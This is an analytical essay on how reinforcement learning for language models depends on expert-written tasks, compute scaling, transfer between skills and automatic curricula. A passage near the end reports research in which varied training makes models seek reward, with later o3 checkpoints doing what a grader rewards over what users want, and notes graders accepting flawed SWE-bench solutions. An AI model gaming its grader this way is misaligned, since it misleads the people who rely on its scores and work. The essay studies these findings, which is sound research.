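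Models now supply most of the knowledge needed to write rubrics for common medical questions. Reference answers still improved the models' rubrics in the 2025 experiments, and experts will probably matter more where professional knowledge is rare or unpublished. A model writing a rubric can also miss details that it could recognise in an example. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that a small model's rubrics lacked many of the fine clinical criteria in human-written ones, and that showing the model experts' rubrics for similar questions helped.

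Taste is the hardest of the three for models to supply, judging by the question about savings and the small gains from Opus 5's rubrics. But experts don't always have to supply it separately for each question, since 29 principles recovered much of the value of the physicians' rubrics.

Models can now do much of the error-checking. They apply criteria about as consistently as doctors and can find gaps by comparing answers. They are worse at predicting errors before training. When Gunjal and colleagues removed model-written penalties from their rubrics, the score stayed at 37.2%, and *RubricHub* reports that rubrics scored 66.2 on HealthBench without penalties and 63.2 with them. Gunjal and colleagues suggested that writing a useful penalty often takes human experience of how an answer can go wrong.

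Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve model-written rubrics. Their employer, Handshake AI, sells expert data and would benefit from that advice, but the evidence on taste supports it. They say this approach saves an enormous amount of time compared with writing rubrics from scratch. If so, human effort per rubric is falling, though a reviewer must still notice what a rubric leaves out.

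## Experiments that increase reinforcement learning compute on a given set of tasks

Once someone has written a task and its grader, a lab can train on it for as long as it has spare compute. The lab pays for the human work only once if more compute keeps improving the model, but it may have to buy more tasks if the improvement stops.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experimental model of January 2025, reached 77.9% on the AIME contest with RL but no fine-tuning. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the model answered each question several times and only its most common answer counted. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 10,400 training steps of 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts.

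The answers grew much longer during training, as the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy jumped. Some of the gain therefore came from more computation per attempt rather than more attempts.

R1-Zero is weaker evidence about increasing compute on a fixed set of tasks. Its training went through the questions only 1.6 times on average, so DeepSeek had plenty of questions as well as compute.

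For the finished R1, DeepSeek added human guidance beyond the example conversations and fine-tuning. It rewarded the model for reasoning in a single language, which made the answers easier to read but slightly lowered performance. It also trained a safety grader on 106,000 answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The last stage of RL had 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used learned preference rewards only in the final 400. Models can exploit these rewards, so extra computation can make the model worse.

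### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) measuring how RL performance changes with computation. In most experiments they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the same problems repeatedly. They tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. Its pass rate followed an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

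score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ [1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B]

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling and C is the computation used so far. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model's score starts at 0.20, with a ceiling of 0.60, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and an exponent of 1. After 10,000 hours its score is 0.20 + 0.40 ÷ 2, or 0.40. After 90,000 hours it is 0.56, and after 900,000 hours about 0.596, so the last 810,000 hours add less than four percentage points.

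The table compares this method with a faster one, which has half the midpoint, and with one that has a ceiling of 0.70.

| GPU-hours | Original method | Midpoint of 5,000 hours | Ceiling of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.400 | 0.467 | 0.450 |
| 90,000 | 0.560 | 0.579 | 0.650 |
| 900,000 | 0.596 | 0.598 | 0.695 |

The faster method is the best choice for a laboratory that stops at 10,000 hours, but its advantage over the original has almost disappeared by 900,000 hours. Khatri and colleagues related this to the bitter lesson, because a method that looks better in small experiments can turn out worse in large ones.

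In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A different formula for turning advantages into weight updates, larger batches, longer attempts and a larger model also raised it. Other choices mostly affected how quickly performance approached the ceiling, such as how to scale the advantages and whether some chips kept generating attempts while others updated the weights. Khatri and colleagues put the choice and order of tasks in this group too, although in one test the ceiling rose when they dropped problems that the model already passed at least 90% of the time.

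ScaleRL is a recipe that combines the best choices. Most versions with one of those choices undone reached nearly the same ceiling, so a change that matters a lot in one recipe may matter little in another. ScaleRL's progress was also predictable. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run closely matched the second half.

A plateau therefore doesn't prove that a laboratory has exhausted its tasks. The ceiling rose by nine points while the problems stayed the same, and a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. But Khatri and colleagues did not vary the number of problems, so we can't use their formula to estimate how much the ceiling depends on that number.

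It can be hard to tell whether a ceiling exists at all. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of training. One was a sigmoid, which levels off, and the other was a line that rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in computation. The two were often nearly indistinguishable. When training continued to 350 steps, a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off.

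### One training example, and no reward at all

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen mathematics model on a single problem, copying it 128 times to fill each batch and sampling eight answers per copy. The model's score on MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score. Across six mathematics tests, the model averaged 35.7% after training on the single problem and 36.7% after training on a set of 7,500.

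One of the problems that worked well is to calculate the speed of the wind from its pressure on a sail. The answer key has 12.8 miles per hour, but the correct figure is closer to 12.7. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%. Training on this problem still helped, even though the answer key had the less accurate answer.

The model learned to solve its one training problem almost every time within 100 steps, yet its average score on other problems kept rising, including by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. This is surprising because GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group succeeds. Occasional failures may have supplied some signal, and the training objective also included a term that encourages varied answers.

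That term alone, with no reward for correct answers, raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points. Wang, Yang and colleagues saw similar improvements in a larger Qwen model and a small Llama model. A training signal with no information about which answers are correct can't have taught these models mathematics. Part of the gain from ordinary training, whether on one problem or a large set, came from the model learning to present answers in the format the test required. A higher MATH500 score for one of these models is therefore poor evidence that the training tasks were good, unless the researchers also tried training without a useful reward.

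*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved scores in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem that combined several disciplines worked better than natural ones, and this approach beat training on larger datasets. So careful task design can sometimes make up for a lack of tasks, at least in subjects that pretraining covers well.

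### What the model could already do

If training on one problem is enough, the model must already have had most of the ability. Researchers can check this by giving the original model many attempts at a problem. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will probably fail on a single try but will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,024. RL could greatly improve its single-try score just by making the successful approach more common.

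Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after RL on 48,000 mathematics problems. The trained model usually did better on a single try but solved fewer problems when given 1,024 tries at each, apparently because training had made some rare but useful approaches even rarer. On BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, both measures improved. The single-try score rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved at least once rose from 34.0% to 51.0%.

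They also sorted the answers to 240 questions by the strategy used. The original model used an average of 3.24 strategies per question, and the trained model used 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that these strategies were new, since a strategy that the original model used in 2% of its answers would have about a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

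Longer RL training may teach a model new strategies as well as make existing ones more common. Khatri and colleagues summarise a 2025 project, ProRL, that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. ProRL's researchers reported that the model found solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities. The model may instead have learned to use rare strategies more often. Cheng and colleagues proved that, in a simplified mathematical model of RL, this can increase the range of problems solved without creating any new strategy. ProRL also used a wide variety of tasks, so its results don't isolate the effect of longer training.

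Chess allows a more controlled test because researchers can train small models from scratch. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning and then used RL on chess puzzles. A model's prediction error in pretraining was a good guide to its performance after a given amount of RL. Models that had seen more chess in pretraining also improved faster during RL. The same expert-written task may therefore be worth more to a laboratory with a better pretrained model.

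### Toby Ord's estimate and Epoch AI's reply

Further RL could keep improving models but be too expensive. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much computation to answer raised the model's AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL computation raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL computation. A later chart covering o1 and its successor o3 fits this estimate, with a 10,000-fold increase in RL computation raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

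Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the one before. According to estimates he cites, a model would need about 1,000 times as much computation when answering to match the gain from that increase. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as answering does, so a similar gain would take about a million times as much RL computation.

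Scaling up RL was cheap at first because laboratories started with so little of it. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached this point with Grok 4, that other leading laboratories were close, and that cheap gains from RL would soon end.

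Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agreed with much of this but considered the 10,000-fold figure poorly supported. OpenAI's charts for o1 have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, although those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3.

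The reply also disputes how long high running costs would last. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The price per token was higher in December, so the cost fell less than the token count, by about a factor of three in eight months.

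Ord's charts don't show the effect of increasing compute while the tasks stay fixed, because OpenAI could have changed its tasks between models. Epoch AI thought RL had probably become more efficient since o1 and o3, largely because labs had better and more varied tasks and environments. If Epoch AI is right, that is a good reply to Ord, but continued progress would then depend on a supply of new tasks.

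### More tasks with the same training

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how the variety of training problems affects results. Each of its environments is a program that generates endless problems of one kind, such as sorting a list of numbers, and checks the answers. The researchers trained each of four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with otherwise identical settings, and tested them on 50 unseen environments. All four models did better with each larger collection. A single environment already supplies unlimited problems, so the improvement came from adding different kinds of problem.

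Zeng and colleagues also used a later version of the ProRL model, which had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of training on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average across six reasoning tests by 0.49 points. Training it instead on 400 new environments for about 1,100 GPU-hours raised the average by 3.37 points, about 22 times the gain per GPU-hour.

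Some of this advantage may not have come from new tasks. The new environments automatically became harder as the model improved, while the old problems did not. A different team did the extra training on the old problems, so the methods may also have differed. Zeng and colleagues built all 400 environments by hand, after finding that leading models could not reliably write good ones without human help.

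A larger collection of tasks also helped models learn to operate a computer. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen model on 1,400, 3,000 or 12,000 tasks, with the same starting point and settings. The model began at about 53% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday computer use. Its score levelled off closer to 53% with the two smaller sets, while with 12,000 tasks it reached the highest peak and showed no sign of levelling off. The largest experiments were run only once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

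In a separate test of supervised fine-tuning by Wang, Lu and colleagues, quantity mattered more than variety. Spreading 3,000 demonstrations across 80 environments instead of 10 helped modestly, and doubling the number of demonstrations across the same 80 environments helped considerably more.

Software can also create variety from tasks people have already built. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) joined environments by using the output of one as the input of another. A model might have to carry out several operations in turn, or work out which order of operations produces a given result. The table compares training on 300 separate environments with training on combinations of them, using the same number of problems and training steps.

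| Model | Before training | Separate environments | Combined environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model | 48.2 | 48.8 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.8 | 60.1 | 61.1 |

Training on combinations of 50 environments worked about as well as training on 300 separately. But the combined problems have more steps and probably needed longer answers, so the two methods may have used different amounts of compute.

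Adding prompts seems to help chat more than mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 chat prompts produced length-corrected AlpacaEval scores of 34.8, 46.4 and 61.2. The MATH500 score rose from 71.6 to 76.4 with the first 1,000 prompts but reached only 79.2 with 5,000. The largest set also received four times as many training iterations as the smallest, so extra computation may explain much of the improvement in chat.

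### Whether computation can replace tasks

More computation on the same problems can be a close substitute for a large number of similar problems. In the repetition test from *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, models could train on each mathematics problem up to 25 times with no significant loss in performance. At 100 repetitions they began to overfit and did worse on new problems. Up to 25 repetitions, then, a laboratory could do without 24 of every 25 problems.

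More computation was a poor substitute for new kinds of task. Further training on ProRL's old problems added little, while new environments produced a clear gain. In the *CUA-Gym* runs, further training on 1,400 tasks did not bring the model up to the level it reached with 12,000, at least for the length of training tested. This result also fits the definition of complements in the economic model.

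These experiments mostly used the extra computation to train the same model for more steps. A laboratory can also use it to combine old environments into new ones, or to train a larger model or allow longer attempts, both of which raised the performance ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments without new problems. None of the experiments in this section varied both tasks and computation over several orders of magnitude, so they don't give a reliable estimate of the elasticity of substitution between the two.

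If legal work behaves like mathematics and puzzles, a laboratory that already has a thousand lease-drafting tasks would gain little from another thousand. It would do better to pay lawyers to write tasks for a kind of work the model has never practised.

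## Tests of whether trained skills carry over to new tasks

Much of the dispute over expert data depends on how well trained skills transfer, because that determines how many kinds of work a laboratory can improve with the tasks it buys for one. The estimated cost of covering the whole economy ranged from under $1 billion to $376 billion when only the assumptions about transfer changed.

### Patel's dilemma

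Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that laboratories' purchases of environments show how poorly they expect skills to transfer. If models will soon learn on the job, as a new employee does, he reasoned, it is pointless to rehearse Excel or a web browser in advance. If they won't, then artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, is not imminent.

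Patel illustrated the problem with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel thought the reply missed why employers value people. Each lab prepares its slides differently, and a job involves so many small judgements like this that nobody could build a training programme for every one.

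The first half of the dilemma is too strong, because teaching a skill once may be cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Suppose a model needs $50 of computation to learn a program in each new workplace. Learning it in a million workplaces would cost $50 million, while a detailed replica of the program with 300 tasks might cost a laboratory about $600,000, plus the computation to train on them. Patel accepted this reply for common tools such as browsers, but argued that people underrate how much of most jobs depends on skills specific to one company, and the cost of teaching those skills can't be spread across many workplaces.

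Patel's essay also suggests a better answer. He expects AI systems to pool what their copies learn, and he cites Millidge's suggestion that agents might do jobs and bring their lessons back to a shared model. Then only the first few copies would have to learn Excel on the job, and teaching it in advance would save little. But customers may not let agents share lessons from their private files. Until someone shows that pooling works, AI labs have good reason to buy environments for widely used software, even if they expect models to learn well on the job.

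Patel expects the ability to learn on the job to arrive gradually, although the second half of the dilemma treats it as something a model either has or lacks. He predicted that laboratories would release a first version within about a year, and that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years. In the meantime, models could learn some things at work and rely on rehearsal for others. Sutton and Javed, who told Sequoia Capital that no simulator can match the world's complexity, would still want models to keep learning after release.

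Training might also make a model a better learner. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models practised mathematical proofs with access to a textbook. Those that learned to find what they needed in the book also improved on a test of learning from unfamiliar material. They gained 4.5 percentage points for reasoning with new specialist knowledge and 1.2 points for applying new systems of rules, but got worse at carrying out procedures. Models that trained with a fixed selection of passages did worse than the original model at searching documents. The gains are modest, and a model does not retain what it learns from its prompt once the prompt is gone, so this is only a small part of what Patel wants.

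### Automating AI research first

Some people who expect AGI within five years accept that current training is narrow. They think it only has to produce a superhuman AI researcher, because millions of copies of that researcher could then invent a better way to learn. Patel finds this very implausible. People have worked on that problem for most of a century, and he doubts that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve it. He also points out that a laboratory doesn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint to automate AI research, so buying training data for such skills suggests that it expects something else.

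Neither point is decisive. People can build a system with an ability they lack, and the people who built AlphaZero could not play Go nearly as well as it does. Laboratories also have customers who will pay for slides and spreadsheets now, and a company that expected to automate AI research in two years would still want that revenue. The purchases are better evidence about present models, because a laboratory presumably wouldn't pay $1,000 for a finance task if training on coding tasks already gave its models the same skill.

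Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, raises the more serious objection that models get good at what they practise, and for most jobs they have nothing to practise on. Programming is an exception because the text that programmers produce is the work itself. For other jobs, the internet mostly holds descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He adds that automated researchers confined to a data centre would struggle to tell which of two learning methods was better, because they would have no varied set of real problems to test them on.

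That last claim seems too strong. A laboratory that owns environments from many occupations could hold some occupations out of training, then choose the method that lets models learn them fastest. Expert-written tasks would then be useful for testing models, even if they were no longer needed for training. Reed doubts that success in such tests would carry over to the real economy, because nobody can know what customers will want until somebody tries selling to them. His doubt applies much more to running a company than to reading a lease.

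### Environments inspired by benchmarks

Models keep improving on tests of many kinds, but their scores may not show how well their skills transfer to new tasks. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, was puzzled that models did so well on difficult tests while having much less economic effect. He gave the example of a model that, when asked to fix a bug, might introduce a second one and then bring back the first when the user complained.

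One of Sutskever's explanations was that designers of RL environments take inspiration from the benchmarks. They want a new model to look good at release, so they ask what training would help with the tests that everyone will report. If models also generalise poorly, scores will rise much faster than usefulness. Sutskever compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student who did well after 100 hours would probably have the better career.

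A benchmark score can mislead readers even if no one trains on the test questions. Suppose a laboratory wants a high score on a spreadsheet benchmark and buys 1,000 new tasks with similar files, instructions and graders. The score then measures how well the model does on work much like its practice, while readers take it as a measure of office work in general. Reed gives an example from programming, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench.

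Sutskever was describing incentives and gave no measurement of how often this happens or how much it raises scores. Millidge, who had once taken laboratories' reliance on experts as a sign of slower progress, was fairly optimistic in his conversation with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Although he could imagine models that excel at whatever people put into a benchmark or environment but disappoint elsewhere, he thought this unlikely because RL already generalises to some extent in practice.

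### Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

Researchers can measure transfer properly when they know what a model was trained on. *Where and What to Reward?* describes such experiments on a small base model, Qwen3-4B. Each RL run used 5,000 prompts and the same algorithm, but the runs differed in prompt subject and kind of reward. The researchers also trained models to imitate 5,000 worked examples. The table gives scores in per cent for mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval), science (GPQA-Diamond) and everyday requests (AlpacaEval, corrected for length).

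| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Everyday requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| RL on mathematics, with checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| RL on chat, with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |
| Imitating mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 62.2 | 10.1 | 5.2 |

Mathematics training raised the programming score by 24.4 points, although the mathematics prompts contained almost no programming. It did not improve the science score. It raised the score on everyday requests, but only about half as much as training on chat did. Adding business, economics and history questions with checkable answers raised the everyday score only to 35.1, so covering more subjects didn't make up for a reward based only on the final answer.

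Chat training improved programming by 23.8 points, almost exactly as much as mathematics training did. So most of the programming gain from mathematics training can't have come from anything specific to mathematics. Either both kinds of training taught a very general skill, or both helped the model use programming knowledge it already had from pretraining. In mathematics, more than presentation improved. Answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 19.6%, and correct answers in the wrong format fell from 1.8% to 0.6%. This breakdown doesn't cover programming.

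Imitation transferred much worse than RL. The science score of 10.1% is far below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers rather than forgetting that much science. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also reports that RL on mathematics preserved a model's other skills better than fine-tuning did. However, its gains outside mathematics were limited, which is a problem for a laboratory that wants to improve a model's legal skills rather than just preserve them.

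Cheng and colleagues found less consistent transfer when they trained models from two families, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems made Qwen better at programming but did not improve its results on all tests. Fine-tuning on 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model made Gemma worse on every test outside mathematics, while the smaller Qwen model improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, presumably because solutions from a related model suited it better.

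To explain these mixed results, Cheng and colleagues divided an answer into two stages, choosing a strategy and carrying it out. In their simplified mathematical model, RL eventually leaves only the strategies that similar training problems most often rewarded, in the same proportions as before. On a new task, the chance of choosing a strategy that works is then

chance after training = original share of strategies both favoured and suitable ÷ original share of all favoured strategies

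Suppose a model facing a new kind of problem uses algebra 50% of the time, checks cases 30% of the time and draws a diagram 20% of the time, but only cases and diagrams work. It has a 50% chance of choosing a method that works. If training leaves it using only algebra and cases, in the same relative proportions, that chance falls to 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5%. If training leaves it using only cases and diagrams, the chance rises to 100%, and if it leaves only algebra, the chance falls to zero. The same mathematics training can therefore help with one task and hurt with another, depending on which methods the task needs and which the model used beforehand.

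Some of Cheng and colleagues' examples fit this account, although real models don't choose from a fixed list. One programming problem was to find places where one pattern occurs near another. In all 16 of its answers, the original Qwen model compared every pair of places. After training only on mathematics, it used a faster method, binary search, in 11 of 16 answers.

The gains were less clear in a larger, newer model. In *ROSS* (2026), researchers continued training a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on its own earlier attempts. Training on mathematics attempts improved every programming and instruction-following score they measured. Training on programming attempts changed the scores for three sets of contest mathematics by −1.77, +1.61 and +2.70 points, which is little evidence that it helped or hurt.

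Most of these experiments test single questions and answers, while expert-written office tasks take many steps. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) points out the same limitation in earlier work on transfer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) comes somewhat closer to office tasks with a model that predicts how software will respond to an agent's actions. The researchers trained it with RL on command-line sessions alone and tested it in three other settings.

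| Setting | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line (the training setting) | 32.8 | 47.0 | 14.2 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 11.5 |
| Search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| Calls to other applications | 53.5 | 58.5 | 5.0 |

The model improved about four-fifths as much in two of the untrained settings as in the trained one, and about one-third as much in the other. The researchers concluded that RL reinforces general knowledge of how environments behave. RL probably did reinforce existing knowledge, since the gains appeared within 10 training steps, too soon for the model to have learned much. The experiment didn't test deciding what a customer needs, which is harder to generalise than predicting what a program will do.

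### What varied training favours

Mathematics is a single subject, whereas laboratories train models on thousands of tasks from many fields, and this variety should favour general strategies over narrow ones. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a game-playing model for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the model learned to run to the right. If the coin had moved from level to level, running right would often have failed, and looking for the coin would have earned the reward.

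Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common (*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, 2026). The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

A rough calculation shows why training on more environments can favor general strategies over narrow tricks. Suppose a model initially uses a narrow trick in 10% of its attempts and a general strategy in 1%, and both earn full marks. Ignoring changes in these rates during training, 10,000 attempts at one environment would reinforce the trick about 1,000 times and the general strategy about 100 times. If the same 10,000 attempts were spread over 100 environments, each with its own trick, training would reinforce each trick only about 10 times.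 It would still reinforce the general strategy about 100 times, because success with it in one environment makes the model more likely to use it in the others.

This would give a laboratory a reason to buy a few tasks in each of many fields, even if it cares about only some of them. It also fits the experiments in which Zeng and colleagues' models improved when trained on more kinds of puzzle. But a general strategy isn't always a useful skill. Van der Weij and colleagues give the example of seeking reward, which works everywhere and means working out what the grader rewards and providing that. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler mathematical model, in which enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant, however rarely the AI reasons that way at first.

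A reward-seeking model's skills would transfer very well to new tasks with graders, including benchmarks, but perhaps poorly to work that nobody grades. This would produce the same gap Sutskever described, even if no laboratory copied a benchmark.

There is some evidence that RL has this effect. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in far more than the variety of their training, so their different results don't test the prediction. Testing it would require training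 some copies of one model on few environments and others on many, then comparing them.

### Proteins, a humanoid and an employee's job

The most capable models can now do tasks that seem far from any an expert would have written for them. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job usually done by specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, designs based on GPT-6.2's work showed evidence of binding to all five target molecules, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to OpenAI. Specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so the results weren't due to the general model alone.

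The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. Patel had used robotics as his clearest example of how poorly models learn, since people can operate a robot by remote control after little practice, while developers have to collect demonstrations in a thousand homes. His example is weaker if a language model can move a humanoid at all. But the test covered only ten simulated tasks, without the variation between real homes that made the demonstrations necessary.

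Both results would be impressive cases of transfer if OpenAI had trained these models only on unrelated work, but it doesn't publish a list of its training tasks. GPT-6's 11% may be the result of biologists writing thousands of protein problems for it, or the skill may have come from scientific papers in pretraining and more general training in reasoning and programming. The robot result is uncertain for the same reason, and simulators make it easy to generate many movement tasks without experts. Artificial Analysis ran its own test, so a laboratory couldn't choose tasks that favoured its model, but it could still have trained the model on similar ones.

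In Epoch AI's November 2026 test, by contrast, no model met the standard Epoch had set for an employee. This seems to support Patel, who stressed how much of a job people learn after they start, but a failure is as hard to interpret as a success. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, told Patel that models keep getting held back by areas where their judgement is weaker or they can't check their own work well enough. A model might have acquired nine of the ten skills a job needs through transfer and still fail because it lacks the tenth. Or its developers might have trained it heavily on that kind of work, in which case its failure would be evidence about the limits of practice rather than about transfer.

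Reed infers that RL does not generalise well, because he would expect the laboratories to have demonstrated it by now if it did. The inference is reasonable but not strong, since a convincing demonstration would require a laboratory to tell its competitors what it trained on and what it left out.

Outsiders can partly check a laboratory's result by repeating its experiment with open materials. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI study in which RL on realistic situations made a model more truthful and cautious well beyond the situations it had trained on. OpenAI's environments and data were unavailable, so they wrote their own. The improvement carried over to fields held out of training on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, but it was much weaker on two other models. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models, or that the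 newer models had less room to improve.

A laboratory could settle the question for its own models by training one without any biology tasks. If that model designed proteins about as well as one trained with the tasks, the laboratory could stop paying biologists to write them.

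## Experiments with automatic curricula: systems that choose or write their own tasks

A laboratory could also stop paying people to write tasks if a computer could write them. The main difficulty is keeping the tasks neither too easy nor too hard as the model improves. Self-play did this for AlphaZero, and researchers have tried to do the same outside board games with automatic curricula, in which an algorithm picks or creates each new task to suit the learner.

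### Obstacle courses that change with the walker

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses generated by an algorithm. The algorithm starts with flat ground and a walker controlled by an untrained neural network. It trains each walker on its own course. Once a walker scores at least 200, the algorithm can randomly change the obstacles to make new courses, each with its own copy of a walker. It also regularly tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

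The system keeps a new course only if its walker initially scores between 50 and 300. A walker loses 100 points for falling, succeeds at 230, and can score over 300 on flat ground if it walks well, so this range excludes courses that are far too hard or already easy.

POET produced courses with wide gaps, rough hills and tall stumps, and walkers that could cross them. When Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on three of these courses, the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling. A simple curriculum that made one course steadily harder did better, but usually failed to reach the most difficult courses.

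Without moving walkers between courses, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. A copy placed on a course with small stumps eventually learned to stand up and jump. The algorithm then moved the standing walker back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349, compared with 309 for the crouching one after the same amount of training.

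These comparisons favour POET somewhat, because Wang and colleagues chose the test courses from those POET had already solved. Each run also took about 10 days on 256 processor cores. Nobody had to design the sequence of courses, but people did choose the score limits and the five obstacle settings that the algorithm could change (stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and roughness).

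### Regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a network to make the tasks. Their method, PAIRED, has three networks. One builds a maze by placing the start, the goal and the walls, and two agents then try to solve it. One agent is the learner, and the other provides a standard of comparison. The maze-builder's reward is an estimate of the learner's regret:

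regret = comparison agent's score − learner's score

Suppose that reaching the goal earns up to 1 point, with more for a shorter route.

| Maze | Comparison agent | Learner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The goal is next to the start | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Only the comparison agent has learned to solve it | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The maze-builder's reward is regret, the comparison agent's score minus the learner's, so it gains nothing from an impossible maze or a trivial one. If it were rewarded only for making the learner fail, it would do best by walling off the goal. Among mazes the learner fails, the maze-builder earns more from simpler ones. If the comparison agent scores 0.90 on a short maze and 0.60 on a long one, and the learner scores 0 on both, the short maze earns the larger reward. Once the learner can solve the short maze, the maze-builder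 has to find a harder one.

Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on mazes that people had designed. On one called Labyrinth, the PAIRED learner succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for a learner trained on mazes built to make it fail and 0% for one trained on random mazes. On another maze, the success rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. PAIRED helped, but its learner still failed most of the time.

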